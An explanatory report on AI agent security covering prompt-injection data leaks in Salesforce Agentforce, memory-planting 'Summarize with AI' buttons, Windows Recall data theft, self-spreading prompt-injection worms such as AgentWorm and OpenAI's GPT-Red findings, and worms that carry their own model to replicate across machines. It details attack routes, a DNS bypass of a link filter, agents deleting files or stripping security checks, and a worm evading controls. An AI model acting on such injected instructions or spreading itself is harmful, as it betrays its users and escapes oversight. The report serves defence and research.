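Salesforce's Agentforce agents work with customer records, some of which come from strangers. A company can put a form on its website for people who want a sales call, and whatever they type goes straight into its customer database. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the security company Zenity used such a form for an attack called SalesBleed, which it disclosed on 24 September 2026.

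Zenity submitted a form with instructions hidden in it. When an agent later processed the record during routine work, it followed the instructions and looked up company names and deal sizes. Zenity said the instructions could have targeted anything the agent's query tool could reach. The attacker needed no account with the victim company, and nobody there had to click on anything.

Salesforce used a safeguard called Trusted URLs to stop agents from producing links to unapproved sites. Zenity got around it through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the server behind a website's name. Looking up a name sends it to whoever runs the domain, so an attacker who runs the domain can receive data hidden in the name even if no page loads. Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August.

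Salesforce added Trusted URLs after an earlier leak, ForcedLeak, which Willison described in September 2025. Researchers noticed that an Agentforce list of approved domains included one that had expired, so they registered it and received customer data on their own server. Salesforce also corrected the list. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded another case, in which the company Capsule Security used public forms to take data from Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both vendors issued patches, and SalesBleed followed five months later.

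Each time, Salesforce blocked the route by which data could leave. The form still passes strangers' text to an agent that can query the customer database, because the product is designed to do that. Zenity warned that other vendors' agents can be exposed in the same way. The conditions it lists match the lethal trifecta, with displayed links or images as the means of sending data out.

### Companies that plant recommendations

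All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. The best evidence that people tamper with assistants' memories in real use comes from marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft reported on company websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary of the page and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

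Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, not criminal groups. They worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts tried to store entire advertisements in the assistant's memory. Free tools made the buttons easy to add, and the tools' makers advertised them as a way to get AI systems to cite a website more often.

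These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not measure how many assistants saved the instruction or changed their recommendations, and it said the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own Copilot. The figures cover only links found in email traffic. The researchers also studied patterns on the public web but did not report how many attempts they saw there.

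This is closer to adware than to spyware, because the prompts sent no data back to the companies. But they used the same kind of access that SpAIware needed. The method is hard to defend against because the text arrives as the user's own message and not in a document, so a system that correctly treats web pages as untrusted may still accept it. Microsoft also pointed out that many of the sites had comment sections. An assistant that has learned to trust a site may give more weight to what strangers post there.

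### Recall: a record worth stealing

An assistant can also put its user at risk without prompt injection if it collects too much data and protects it badly. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a special AI chip. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, reads the text in it, and lets the user search everything that has been on the screen. Microsoft says the data stays on the computer.

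In the original design, Recall was on by default and stored its database unencrypted where any program on the machine could read it. Malware could therefore copy what Recall had recorded instead of spying on the user itself. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reports that two researchers extracted the data. Alexander Hagenah wrote a tool, TotalRecall, to do it. Kevin Beaumont ran ordinary data-stealing malware on a computer with Recall, and it got the data out before Microsoft's antivirus software caught it.

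Microsoft withdrew Recall in June 2024, before its launch. According to a timeline by Vivian Voss, a redesigned version went to testers that November and to all owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025. Users now have to turn Recall on themselves and unlock it with a face, fingerprint or PIN. The database is encrypted and isolated from other programs, and a filter is meant to leave out passwords and card numbers. When The Register tested the filter in August 2025, it blocked a bank account's number but let through screens showing the balance and deposits.

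Hagenah released TotalRecall Reloaded in 2026. TechSpot reports that the tool needs no administrator rights and does not break the encryption. It waits until the user has unlocked Recall, then takes the decrypted data from the program that displays it. Hagenah described the encrypted storage as strong but the protection around it as weak. Beaumont confirmed that the technique worked and said that it set off no security alerts.

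Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying the behaviour fell within Recall's documented security design. Microsoft reasoned that the tool runs as the logged-in user, who is entitled to see the data. Windows treats most programs this way, but data-stealing malware commonly runs as the logged-in user too, so the redesign protects against it less than the encryption suggests. Such malware could take its own screenshots on any computer, but only from the day it arrived, whereas with Recall it can also get screenshots from the months before.

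Few people are exposed so far. The BL:UF reported in September 2026 that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall. The University of Pennsylvania's security office has told its administrators to disable Recall. Microsoft is also testing a more modest alternative, an app that saves only what the user chooses to put in it (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*). According to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*, the app is now called Context Vault and users have to install it from Microsoft's store. Microsoft apparently still plans a wider release of Recall after some changes, according to a German report from November 2026, *Windows 11: Microsoft arbeitet an neuer Recall-Funktion*.

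In August 2026 OpenAI released a similar feature, Computer History, as an option in ChatGPT's macOS app. Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity* explains that it records clicks, typing and switches between apps, but not screenshots, and turns them into memories that ChatGPT can consult. Recall's data is mainly at risk from malware already on the computer, but ChatGPT also reads web pages and connected mailboxes. If a prompt injection in one of these got past ChatGPT's defences, the attacker might be able to reach the record without installing anything.

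## How does an attack spread from one AI agent to another?

The text that researchers planted in ChatGPT's memory or Copilot's mailbox stayed with one user or company. An attacker would have to plant it again to reach another victim. A worm spreads on its own, because each system it takes over passes it to the next.

The office manager's assistant could spread an attack without any new tools. Suppose the planted email also tells the assistant to quote the whole email in every reply it sends. When the assistant replies to a supplier, the supplier's own assistant reads the quoted email. If that assistant follows the instructions too, it will send copies to the supplier's contacts without anyone having to click on anything.

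The attack spreads only if the first assistant reproduces the text well enough for it to still work, its output reaches another agent, and that agent acts on it. The worms described here are all text and run on whatever model the victim already uses; worms that carry their own model are a separate threat.

### Morris II

In 2024 Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton built a worm for email assistants and called it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Their test assistants stored incoming mail in a database and retrieved relevant messages when drafting a reply. The worm was an email containing a prompt that made the model repeat the prompt in its output. When an assistant retrieved this email, its draft included a copy of the prompt. The recipient's assistant stored the reply in its own database, where a later search could retrieve it and start the process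 again.

Morris II showed that a prompt could copy itself from one assistant to another, but it was tested only on simplified assistants built for research. Its influence also ended once an assistant stopped retrieving the poisoned email, as Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm*. They set out to build a worm that would survive restarts and spread through software that people really use.

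### OpenClaw's startup files

That software was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026, by the project's own count. An OpenClaw agent can run commands, browse the web, manage files and connect to more than 50 messaging services. Owners often put their agents in group chats with other people and other agents.

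The agent gets its standing instructions from text files on the owner's computer. These include SOUL.md, which describes its personality and limits, and AGENTS.md, which sets out its working procedures, including what to do at the start of each session. The scaffolding loads these files into the context window every time a session begins, without checking who wrote them or whether they have changed. The agent can also edit them.

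This makes the files a more powerful form of persistent memory than the notes ChatGPT saves about its users. If a stranger gets a line into AGENTS.md, the model treats it as one of the owner's own instructions.

AgentWorm, which first appeared in March 2026 under the name ClawWorm, exploits this in a three-part cycle:

1. **Persist.** An infected agent posts a message in a shared chat that presents a change to AGENTS.md as routine setup. If another agent accepts it, that agent edits its own file. The edit adds steps to the startup procedure and a rule about what to post in group chats.
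2. **Execute.** When the next session starts, the scaffolding loads the changed file and the agent carries out the added steps.
3. **Propagate.** The new rule makes the agent add the worm's message to its ordinary posts, where other agents read it.

An attacker only needs to be able to post in a chat that agents read, and doesn't need access to anyone's computer. In one recorded run, an agent infected a second, which then tried to infect a newcomer to the chat, all within two minutes.

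Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of delivering the change. The infected agent could link to a web page that contained it, paste the text into the chat, or recommend a skill whose setup instructions made the change. The skill would come from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. Attackers have also put malicious skills in real marketplaces.

The worm was also tested with three payloads, which are the harmful tasks it carries. One collected information about the computer, and another wasted its processing power. The third made the agent fetch orders from a web address every time it started, an arrangement known as a command-and-control channel.

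### What the trials found

Zhang and colleagues ran each combination of delivery route and payload 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. They infected the first agent themselves and then left the agents to talk. The infected agent could make up to three attempts on its target, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. A trial counted as a success only if the target changed its file, carried out the payload after a restart, and passed the worm on when it later received an ordinary message.

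The worm succeeded in 63% of trials. The results varied widely by model and route:

| Model | Web page | Skill | Text in chat | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

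Skills were the most successful route overall. GLM-5 resisted most of the web pages and chat messages but accepted nine in ten of the changes that came through a skill. Its caution apparently depended more on how the text arrived than on its content. But the 82% figure may somewhat overstate the worm's success. Zhang and colleagues list "pre-installed skill packages" among the parts of the experiment they scripted, so the figure probably doesn't account for how often an agent would refuse to install the skill.

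The worm succeeded more often when it could try again. Its success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 was 54% on the first attempt and 78% within three attempts. Against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, the rate rose from 22% to 40%.

In each of 90 further trials, the researchers restarted an infected agent five times, and it never removed the worm's text from the file. They also let the worm spread through chains of agents, stopping after five hops. It averaged 4.8 hops in chains that used a skill and 4.1 in those that used a web page. It spread this far because every victim received an identical copy.

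When the worm travelled as chat text, the average fell to 3.0 hops. Each agent had to write the message out again, and the wording changed along the way. An order from a coordinator might become a suggestion from a colleague, which the next agent was less likely to follow.

Some agents spread the worm without running its payload. Kimi-K2.5 accepted the change to its file in 65% of trials and passed the worm on in 55%, but ran the payload in only 48%. It often refused the suspicious command at startup while still following the rule about group chats. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". Their owners would see no damage and have little reason to look for an infection.

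Hermes Agent, a framework developed separately from OpenClaw, had the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the worm to it, the worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for OpenClaw. Hermes checks new skills with a scanner of more than 65 rules, which blocked the original payloads every time but did not flag reworded versions. It also loads a skill's full text only when the agent needs it, so the payload could not take effect until a conversation called for that skill.

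Four of the five models were among the ten most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter in March 2026, so the choice was realistic at the time. But none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and all five are old as of December 2026. The results are better evidence about the design of these agents than about how vulnerable the best current models would be to the worm.

### Which defences stopped AgentWorm

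The easiest defence is to write a warning into the agent's instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of rules published by OpenClaw users on four of the models. Without rules, the worm succeeded 65% of the time. General advice to be careful with links and outside commands reduced this to 55%. Adding a rule that outside content is data and not instructions reduced it to 53%. The strictest set also barred the agent from changing its configuration files on instructions from a message, web page or skill, but the worm still succeeded 37% of the time.

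The rules often failed to stop the worm, mainly because both were in the same context window with the same authority. When the general prohibition conflicted with the worm's list of concrete steps, the model often followed the steps.

OpenClaw also has controls that work outside the model. One setting restricts which commands the agent may run, or turns commands off entirely. Another puts the agent's tools in a sandbox, a temporary container whose contents disappear when the session ends. The two had very different effects on the worm:

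| Control | File changed | Payload ran | Worm passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped every payload in the test but hardly slowed the worm. OpenClaw edits files and runs commands with separate tools, so the agent could still change AGENTS.md. The trials counted an attack as successful only if all three parts worked, so the success rate was zero even though agents still spread the worm without running its payload.

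The sandbox stopped the worm on every model and by every route. The worm could still get the agent to edit AGENTS.md, but the agent edited a temporary copy, and the real file never changed. This protection works even when the model follows the worm's instructions, so a more persuasive message would not get around it. An attacker would have to break out of the container or find another way for the worm to survive a restart.

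The sandbox fully protects against AgentWorm, which relies on the startup file. It would not stop a worm that copies itself within a single session without changing any file, as Morris II did when an assistant drafted a reply. The sandbox also discards changes that the owner wants the agent to keep, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much inconvenience this would cause.

Few people seem to use the sandbox. In April 2026, the researchers collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find on GitHub and were able to analyse 82. None enabled the sandbox, and three restricted which commands the agent could run. Fifty of the files were backups or active deployments from real use, and none of these had either control. Of those 50, 31 did require authentication from anyone connecting to the agent. Their owners had thought about security, but authentication does not stop a worm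 that arrives in a chat the agent already reads.

People who publish their configuration may be less careful than others. The sample is also small. Even if nearly 10% of users had adopted the sandbox, for example, the 36 backups could by chance have included none that used it. The survey therefore shows that the sandbox was rare, but can't rule out that some people used it.

Users' complaints suggest why they leave protections off. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approval requests and then loosened the setting. In another case, clicking "Always Allow" for one harmless command gave the agent permission to run the whole command shell, so it could run almost anything. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the sandbox on unless the owner turns it off, in line with the principle of fail-safe defaults.

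### How far could such a worm spread?

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents. They borrowed a standard model from epidemiology in which every agent is either infected or susceptible, and an agent that someone has cleaned can catch the worm again. Time passes in cycles of interaction. The model needs three numbers:

- *k* is the number of other agents that each agent contacts per cycle.
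- *s* is the chance that a contact infects a susceptible agent.
- *g* is the share of infected agents that people clean per cycle.

Start with one infected agent in a healthy population. In one cycle it infects *ks* others, which makes 1 + *ks* infected agents. Cleaning leaves a share of 1 − *g*. The worm grows if more than one infected agent remains on average:

(1 − *g*)(1 + *ks*) > 1, or equivalently *ks* > *g* / (1 − *g*)

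As the worm spreads, more of the agents it reaches already have it. Growth slows until new infections only replace the ones that people clean up. The share of agents infected at that point is

stable infected share = 1 − [−ln(1 − *g*)] / ln(1 + *ks*)

where the logarithms convert changes per cycle into continuous rates. Take the most resistant model, with *s* = 0.40, and suppose each agent has five contacts. Then ln(1 + *ks*) is ln 3, or about 1.10. If people clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the top of the fraction is about 0.051, and the stable share is 1 − 0.051/1.10, or about 95%. If they clean half of the infected agents every cycle, the top is about 0.69 and the share is still 37%.

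The same formula gives these results for other success rates, again with five contacts:

| Success rate | 5% cleaned per cycle | 50% cleaned per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Worm dies out | Worm dies out |
| 2% | 46% infected | Worm dies out |
| 5% | 77% infected | Worm dies out |
| 25% | 94% infected | 15% infected |
| 40% (Kimi-K2.5) | 95% infected | 37% infected |
| 63% (all five models) | 96% infected | 51% infected |
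| 84% (Minimax-M2.5) | 97% infected | 58% infected |

With 5% cleaning, *g* / (1 − *g*) is about 0.053, so with five contacts the worm dies out only if *s* is below about 1%. Halving *s* therefore achieves little if it starts at 84%, but could end the outbreak if it starts at 2%. Ye and colleagues found success rates of 0 to 2% for ordinary injections on most of their models, a range that includes this threshold. The worm would also spread slowly near the threshold. At 2%, starting from one agent, it would need more than 200 cycles to get halfway to its stable level, whereas Zhang and colleagues project that a worm on Minimax-M2.5 would get close to its stable level in seven or eight cycles.

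The formula can also indicate how many agents would need protection. If a share *p* of agents, spread evenly through the population, runs in a sandbox that stops the worm, then only *k*(1 − *p*) contacts can become infected. For *s* = 0.40, *p* would have to exceed 97% if 5% of infected agents were cleaned each cycle, but only 50% if half were cleaned. Protecting most agents and cleaning the rest quickly could stop a worm that neither measure would stop alone.

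The projected percentages are much less certain than these relationships because they depend on the figure of five contacts per cycle, which nobody measured. With one contact per cycle and half the infected agents cleaned, a worm with the average success rate of 63% would die out.

The model also assumes uniform mixing, meaning any agent is equally likely to meet any other. Real agents belong to particular chats and companies. A worm in a small group soon runs out of new targets, although one agent that belongs to many groups could spread it far beyond that group. A cycle also has no fixed length, so seven cycles could take an afternoon or several weeks.

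The success rates came from one test machine, where a relay passed messages between agents in place of a real chat service. Nobody was watching the conversation, and the agents had no other messages to handle. Zhang and colleagues accept that people might notice the strange setup requests and that a real outbreak would be slower. The model also assumes that people clean an infected agent but leave it as vulnerable as before, whereas many owners would change their settings after a real outbreak. Removing the attacker's web page or skill would also immediately stop it from infecting any more agents.

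One error instead makes the model underestimate how easily a worm spreads. The model uses the rate at which all three parts of the attack succeed, but a worm can spread without running its payload. For Kimi-K2.5, the relevant rate would be closer to 55% than 40%. The error would matter most for agents with restricted commands, because the model would put their success rate at zero and predict no outbreak, although 70% of them passed the worm on.

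### Breaking the sequence

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) describes the common pattern behind worms like this one. First, an agent saves attacker-influenced text to a file or other store. Later, something loads that text back into a context window. The agent then does something risky, such as changing its settings or messaging another agent. Zha and Wang call the first step a tainted write, and the text stays labeled as tainted wherever the agent copies it.

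Zha and Wang argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing for AI agents, although security engineers usually worry about writing when they want to prevent tampering and about reading when they want to keep secrets. A poisoned file does nothing until an agent loads it, but then it can change what the agent decides to do next. The agent may read the file weeks after it was written, so a filter that examines each conversation separately can miss the connection.

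Zha and Wang tested the idea on three open-source agent frameworks, which they did not name because the developers were still working on fixes. They wrote a program that searches a framework's source code for paths from stored files to the context window. It found 31 places where an agent could store text that would later be loaded. The frameworks load text from 26 of these places into the part of the window that holds the user's message, and text from the other five into the developer's standing instructions. Agents obeyed planted text more often when it appeared as part of the user's message. Zha and Wang give no percentages, but this result fits Ye and colleagues' finding that an injection is more effective when it sounds like the user.

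The most useful targets were task lists that a framework checks on a schedule, because a worm in one of these could act at the next check without anyone writing to the agent. Starting from a single message, the worm infected a chain of three agents on each framework and another chain that crossed from one framework to another. In a separate test, an agent with few permissions passed the attacker's text to an agent that could run commands. The second agent then acted for the attacker, which made it a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

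Zha and Wang also looked for wordings that would survive being summarised or paraphrased by agents, which had shortened AgentWorm's chains. They used one model to propose wordings, a second to rewrite them as an agent might, and a third to judge whether the instructions had survived. The optimised wordings kept more of their effect, but strong compression could still damage them. Worms could therefore probably spread further through chat text than AgentWorm's average of three hops.

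These tests show that the attack is possible but give little evidence of how often it would work. In one comparison, the worm achieved 100% compliance on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these models are small and now old, and Zha and Wang don't report the number of trials.

The test of permissions is directly relevant to sandboxes. With messaging turned off, the worm survived on the infected agent but could not spread. With file writing turned off, it could still spread during the session but could not survive a restart. Only turning off both stopped it, but an agent that can neither send messages nor write files would be of little use.

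They therefore designed a defence called RTW-A, which leaves both abilities in place and interrupts the sequence. It has four parts:

- Nobody can change the agent's core instruction files while it is running. Updates have to come through a separate, trusted channel.
- The software labels any file containing tainted text. It won't load that file into the context window while the agent has the power to do anything risky. Ordinary programs may still check or process the file, as long as they return only limited results, such as an error code.
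- New memories go into a holding area. The software moves one into permanent memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from an allowed source and expires within a set time. An instruction about future behaviour doesn't fit the format.
- Once the agent has read anything from outside, the software blocks risky actions or asks for approval until it clears the context or an independent check has passed the text.

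Zha and Wang prove that an attacker's text cannot complete the sequence of write, read and risky action in a system that follows these rules. If the text comes back from a file, the second rule stops the agent from reading it with its full powers. If it arrives directly from outside, the last rule blocks any risky action the attacker requests.

This proof is about the software around the model, and it depends mainly on four assumptions. Every relevant read and every risky action must pass through the software's checks. The labels must stay with the text permanently, even if someone renames or moves the file. The system must start out clean and know which files are trustworthy. And the model must never be able to clear its own labels. The conclusion then follows almost directly, because the rules forbid each way of completing the sequence. The theorem is useful because it specifies what an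 engineer would have to build, though building it is difficult in a framework where agents can run arbitrary commands that touch files.

The proof assumes that the software denies the risky action, but the design lets it ask a person for approval instead, which weakens the guarantee. If the person clicks "yes" out of habit, the action goes ahead and completes the sequence.

The defence has the same drawback as David C's rule of thumb about dropping privileges, since an email assistant would need approval for every reply. Zha and Wang tested the defence on one of their three frameworks. They report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work, but they don't say how many legitimate tasks they tried or how much delay the checks added.

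### OpenAI's self-replicating injections

The earlier worms used simplified assistants, open-source frameworks or older models. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", a post describing the same kind of copying by its own recent models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the finding to 27 June.

One attack that can spread between agents came out of work with GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to attack its other models. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it gave GPT-Red an additional goal. The injection had to make the target repeat it somewhere that others could read it, as well as do something harmful.

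The simplest example would work on an assistant much like the office manager's. A user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. The email contained hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the entire message. The assistant did both, so its reply carried the hidden instructions to the recipient. The harm was trivial, but the assistant only needed to be able to read and answer email to copy the instructions. Quoting the previous message is normal in email, which makes this kind of copying hard to recognise as an attack.

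Other examples were more destructive. In one, a fake system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In another, text disguised as a note from earlier in the session led an agent to remove a security check from the script that builds a program. *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026) reports that comments in program code could also carry copies of the attack, which matters because coding agents routinely read code that other agents have written.

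In one attack on the workplace chat service Slack, the attacker split instructions for an AI agent across several messages. The first contained no obviously forbidden request and led the agent to look up the others. The agent eventually sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injected instructions.

In the email and file tests, the attacker and the targets were all internal research versions based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. In the Slack test, a copy of GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, attacked another copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI had released stronger models by the time it published the post.

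These attacks took place in training and test environments with simulated tools, and CBINEWS reports that OpenAI had seen no sign of such an attack in a real incident. According to Cross, each published example shows one agent copying the injection, but none shows a second agent receiving the copy and passing it on. AgentWorm is therefore stronger evidence that a worm can keep spreading from agent to agent, while OpenAI's tests are better evidence that more recent commercial models can copy an injection in the first place.

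Cross reports that OpenAI published the finding because this type of attack was new, although Morris II had used the same basic mechanism in 2024. More importantly, a model found these attacks automatically once OpenAI made copying one of its goals. An outside attacker with a capable model could presumably set up a similar search, though without OpenAI's access to the targets.

Some commercial products have come close to spreading an attack. The ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT, for example, included a form of "worm-like propagation" through connected apps, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

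OpenAI has added self-copying to the attacks that GPT-Red practises, so its future models will encounter such injections in training. Cross also suggests measures outside the model. Agents could pass each other fixed fields, such as a date and a time, instead of free text, so that a worm could not copy itself into the message. A person could also approve bulk messages and changes to shared files. But approving bulk messages would not have caught the email example, where the assistant sent a single reply that its user had asked for.

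In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026), Miessler predicted that the first big AI hack could be such a worm. An attacker could spend months collecting email addresses and web forms, then wait until enough people have connected an AI to their inbox, perhaps in late 2026 or early 2027. This is speculation, but the epidemic model suggests why an attacker might wait. Whether a worm spreads widely depends on *ks*, the success rate multiplied by the number of contacts. If training halves the success rate but each agent writes to twice as many others, the worm spreads just as well as before.

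## What if the worm carries its own AI model?

AgentWorm and other text-based worms can only infect victims who already run AI agents, because they rely on the victim's own model to follow their instructions. A worm can instead carry its own open-weight model. Such a worm breaks into ordinary computers, runs the model on some of them, and uses it to plan the next break-in.

Defenders can usually stop an ordinary worm by patching, because it can only break in using methods its author chose beforehand. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, relied on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. A worm that carries an AI model can examine each machine and write an attack to suit it. If defenders patch one flaw, the worm may find another way in, such as a default password that nobody changed.

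Such a worm is also harder to shut down. Its model runs on hijacked computers, so no AI company can refuse the worm's requests or close its account.

### A worm on a 33-machine network

In June 2026, a team mostly from the University of Toronto reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) that it had built a worm like this. The team used an open-weight model from 2025 without training it further. The model fits on one A100, a graphics processor (GPU) made for data centres.

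The test network had 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They ran many versions of Linux and Windows. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine. These weaknesses were published software flaws or poor security practices, such as default passwords and badly configured services. The worm started on one machine with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses.

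Only five of the machines represented computers with GPUs. The worm was designed to install a copy of the model on any GPU machine it took over. On other machines it installed only the agent software, which sent prompts to a GPU machine and received the model's output. If one GPU machine became unavailable, the software used another. The worm could therefore spread to devices much too weak to run the model, and defenders could not stop it by disabling a single machine.

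Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human involvement after the start. On average, the worm found the planted weakness on 31.3 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

Most individual attempts to break in failed. Only 44% gained full control, and in two-thirds of the failures the model had chosen a suitable method but written faulty code. The worm compensated by trying again from different machines. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, three attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

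1 − (1 − 0.44)³ = 82%

In practice some machines were much harder than others, so the spread slowed once the easy ones had fallen.

The worm could also use flaws that became public after the model's training ended. On three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It didn't discover these flaws, and it had public instructions for exploiting two of them. But a worm that can use such information immediately would have an advantage over any company that takes weeks to install a patch.

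The evidence that the worm can spread and the evidence that it can run on stolen computing power come mostly from different experiments. In the main experiments, every copy of the worm used the same pool of GPUs, because the team had only 30 for all its parallel test networks. The researchers say the shared pool did not inflate the number of infections but may have made the worm spread faster. A separate experiment tested whether the worm could install the model on a GPU machine and start a copy there, which worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

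### How much did the model do by itself?

In earlier tests in 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues gave five leading models 86 tasks related to self-replication, such as obtaining computing resources and copying a model's weights. The models succeeded at many of the tasks, but the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

Guan and colleagues think tests like this underestimated small models by giving them too little supporting software. Their software divided an attack into stages, kept a record of what had failed, and put relevant reference material into the context window. It also included ready-made tools for copying the worm, because the model kept making mistakes when it did this from scratch. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled.

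The experiment therefore shows what skilled attackers could build around an ordinary model, but gives less evidence of what a model could do without their help. This is also why an October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, could still rate autonomous replication as speculative. It based that rating on two 2025 studies, one by Black and colleagues. Neither showed a model sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles, including finding resources and avoiding detection.

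Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported a related experiment in May 2026. Its agents had to break into a computer through a flawed web application, extract login credentials, and install a working model there along with their own software and instructions. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model running on one A100 GPU, succeeded in 33% of attempts, while the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6 to 19%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both copied Qwen's weights rather than their own.

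A successful copy could then attack another machine. Palisade tested only four types of web flaw, a much narrower range than the 33-machine network had. But its agents had to install a model on each new machine, a step the worm's main runs did not include.

### Keeping the worm contained

The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, in some cases to get around security controls on the machine it was using. Guan and colleagues therefore placed all their barriers outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change them, and blocked all outgoing traffic they had not specifically allowed. They also checked each machine directly to confirm infections, because they could not trust logs from a program that could edit itself.

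The researchers also left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and they withheld the code and parts of the design. Before publishing, they consulted their university and informed several Canadian government bodies. They plan to release the test network publicly, but only researchers who pass a vetting process will be able to request the worm. These restrictions make it harder for criminals to copy the work, but also for other scientists to check the results.

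### Could a worm run on household devices?

A worm that needs data-centre GPUs can run on only a limited range of machines. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman released *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which asks whether small models could spread across cheap consumer devices instead. Both researchers work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

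The researchers first tested whether the hardware could run a useful model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that they bought 15 Android TV boxes, each costing about $55 and with 4 GB of memory. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, which was too big for any one box, across all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. The researchers set this network up themselves, and the model did not spread across it.

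They also tested whether a small model could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. The one they tested, with 9 billion parameters, got a model to load and produce text on eight of nine types of hardware. Ordinary malware can't do this, because it runs only on the types of device its author prepared it for.

The researchers ran the replication test on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, not on the TV boxes or any other household device. They put a worm on one of the computers. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them, and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The smaller models could do individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

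No small model completed the whole chain on real household devices, or even on the emulated ones. That is a problem for a worm meant to live on such devices, which would struggle to run a model as large as GLM-5.2. The researchers stated, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They expect small worms that carry their own weights to become possible soon after. One result suggests that better supporting software could also bring such worms sooner. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. But the projection concerns a simplified test, and a small model that passed it would still have to break into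 real devices.

### Were the targets too easy?

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, said Anthropic had "engineered" its experiment to succeed. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password or login.

The instructions matter if the question is whether a model might decide to spread by itself, but much less if the worry is a criminal, who would give the same instructions. The missing login is a more serious problem, because the worm on the 33-machine network failed most often at breaking in. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers had acknowledged this problem, writing that leaving the devices' debug port without authentication made their results an upper bound.

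Real household devices can be easy targets too. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. Kimwolf shows that attackers can break into such devices on a large scale, but it doesn't show that a small model could do so.

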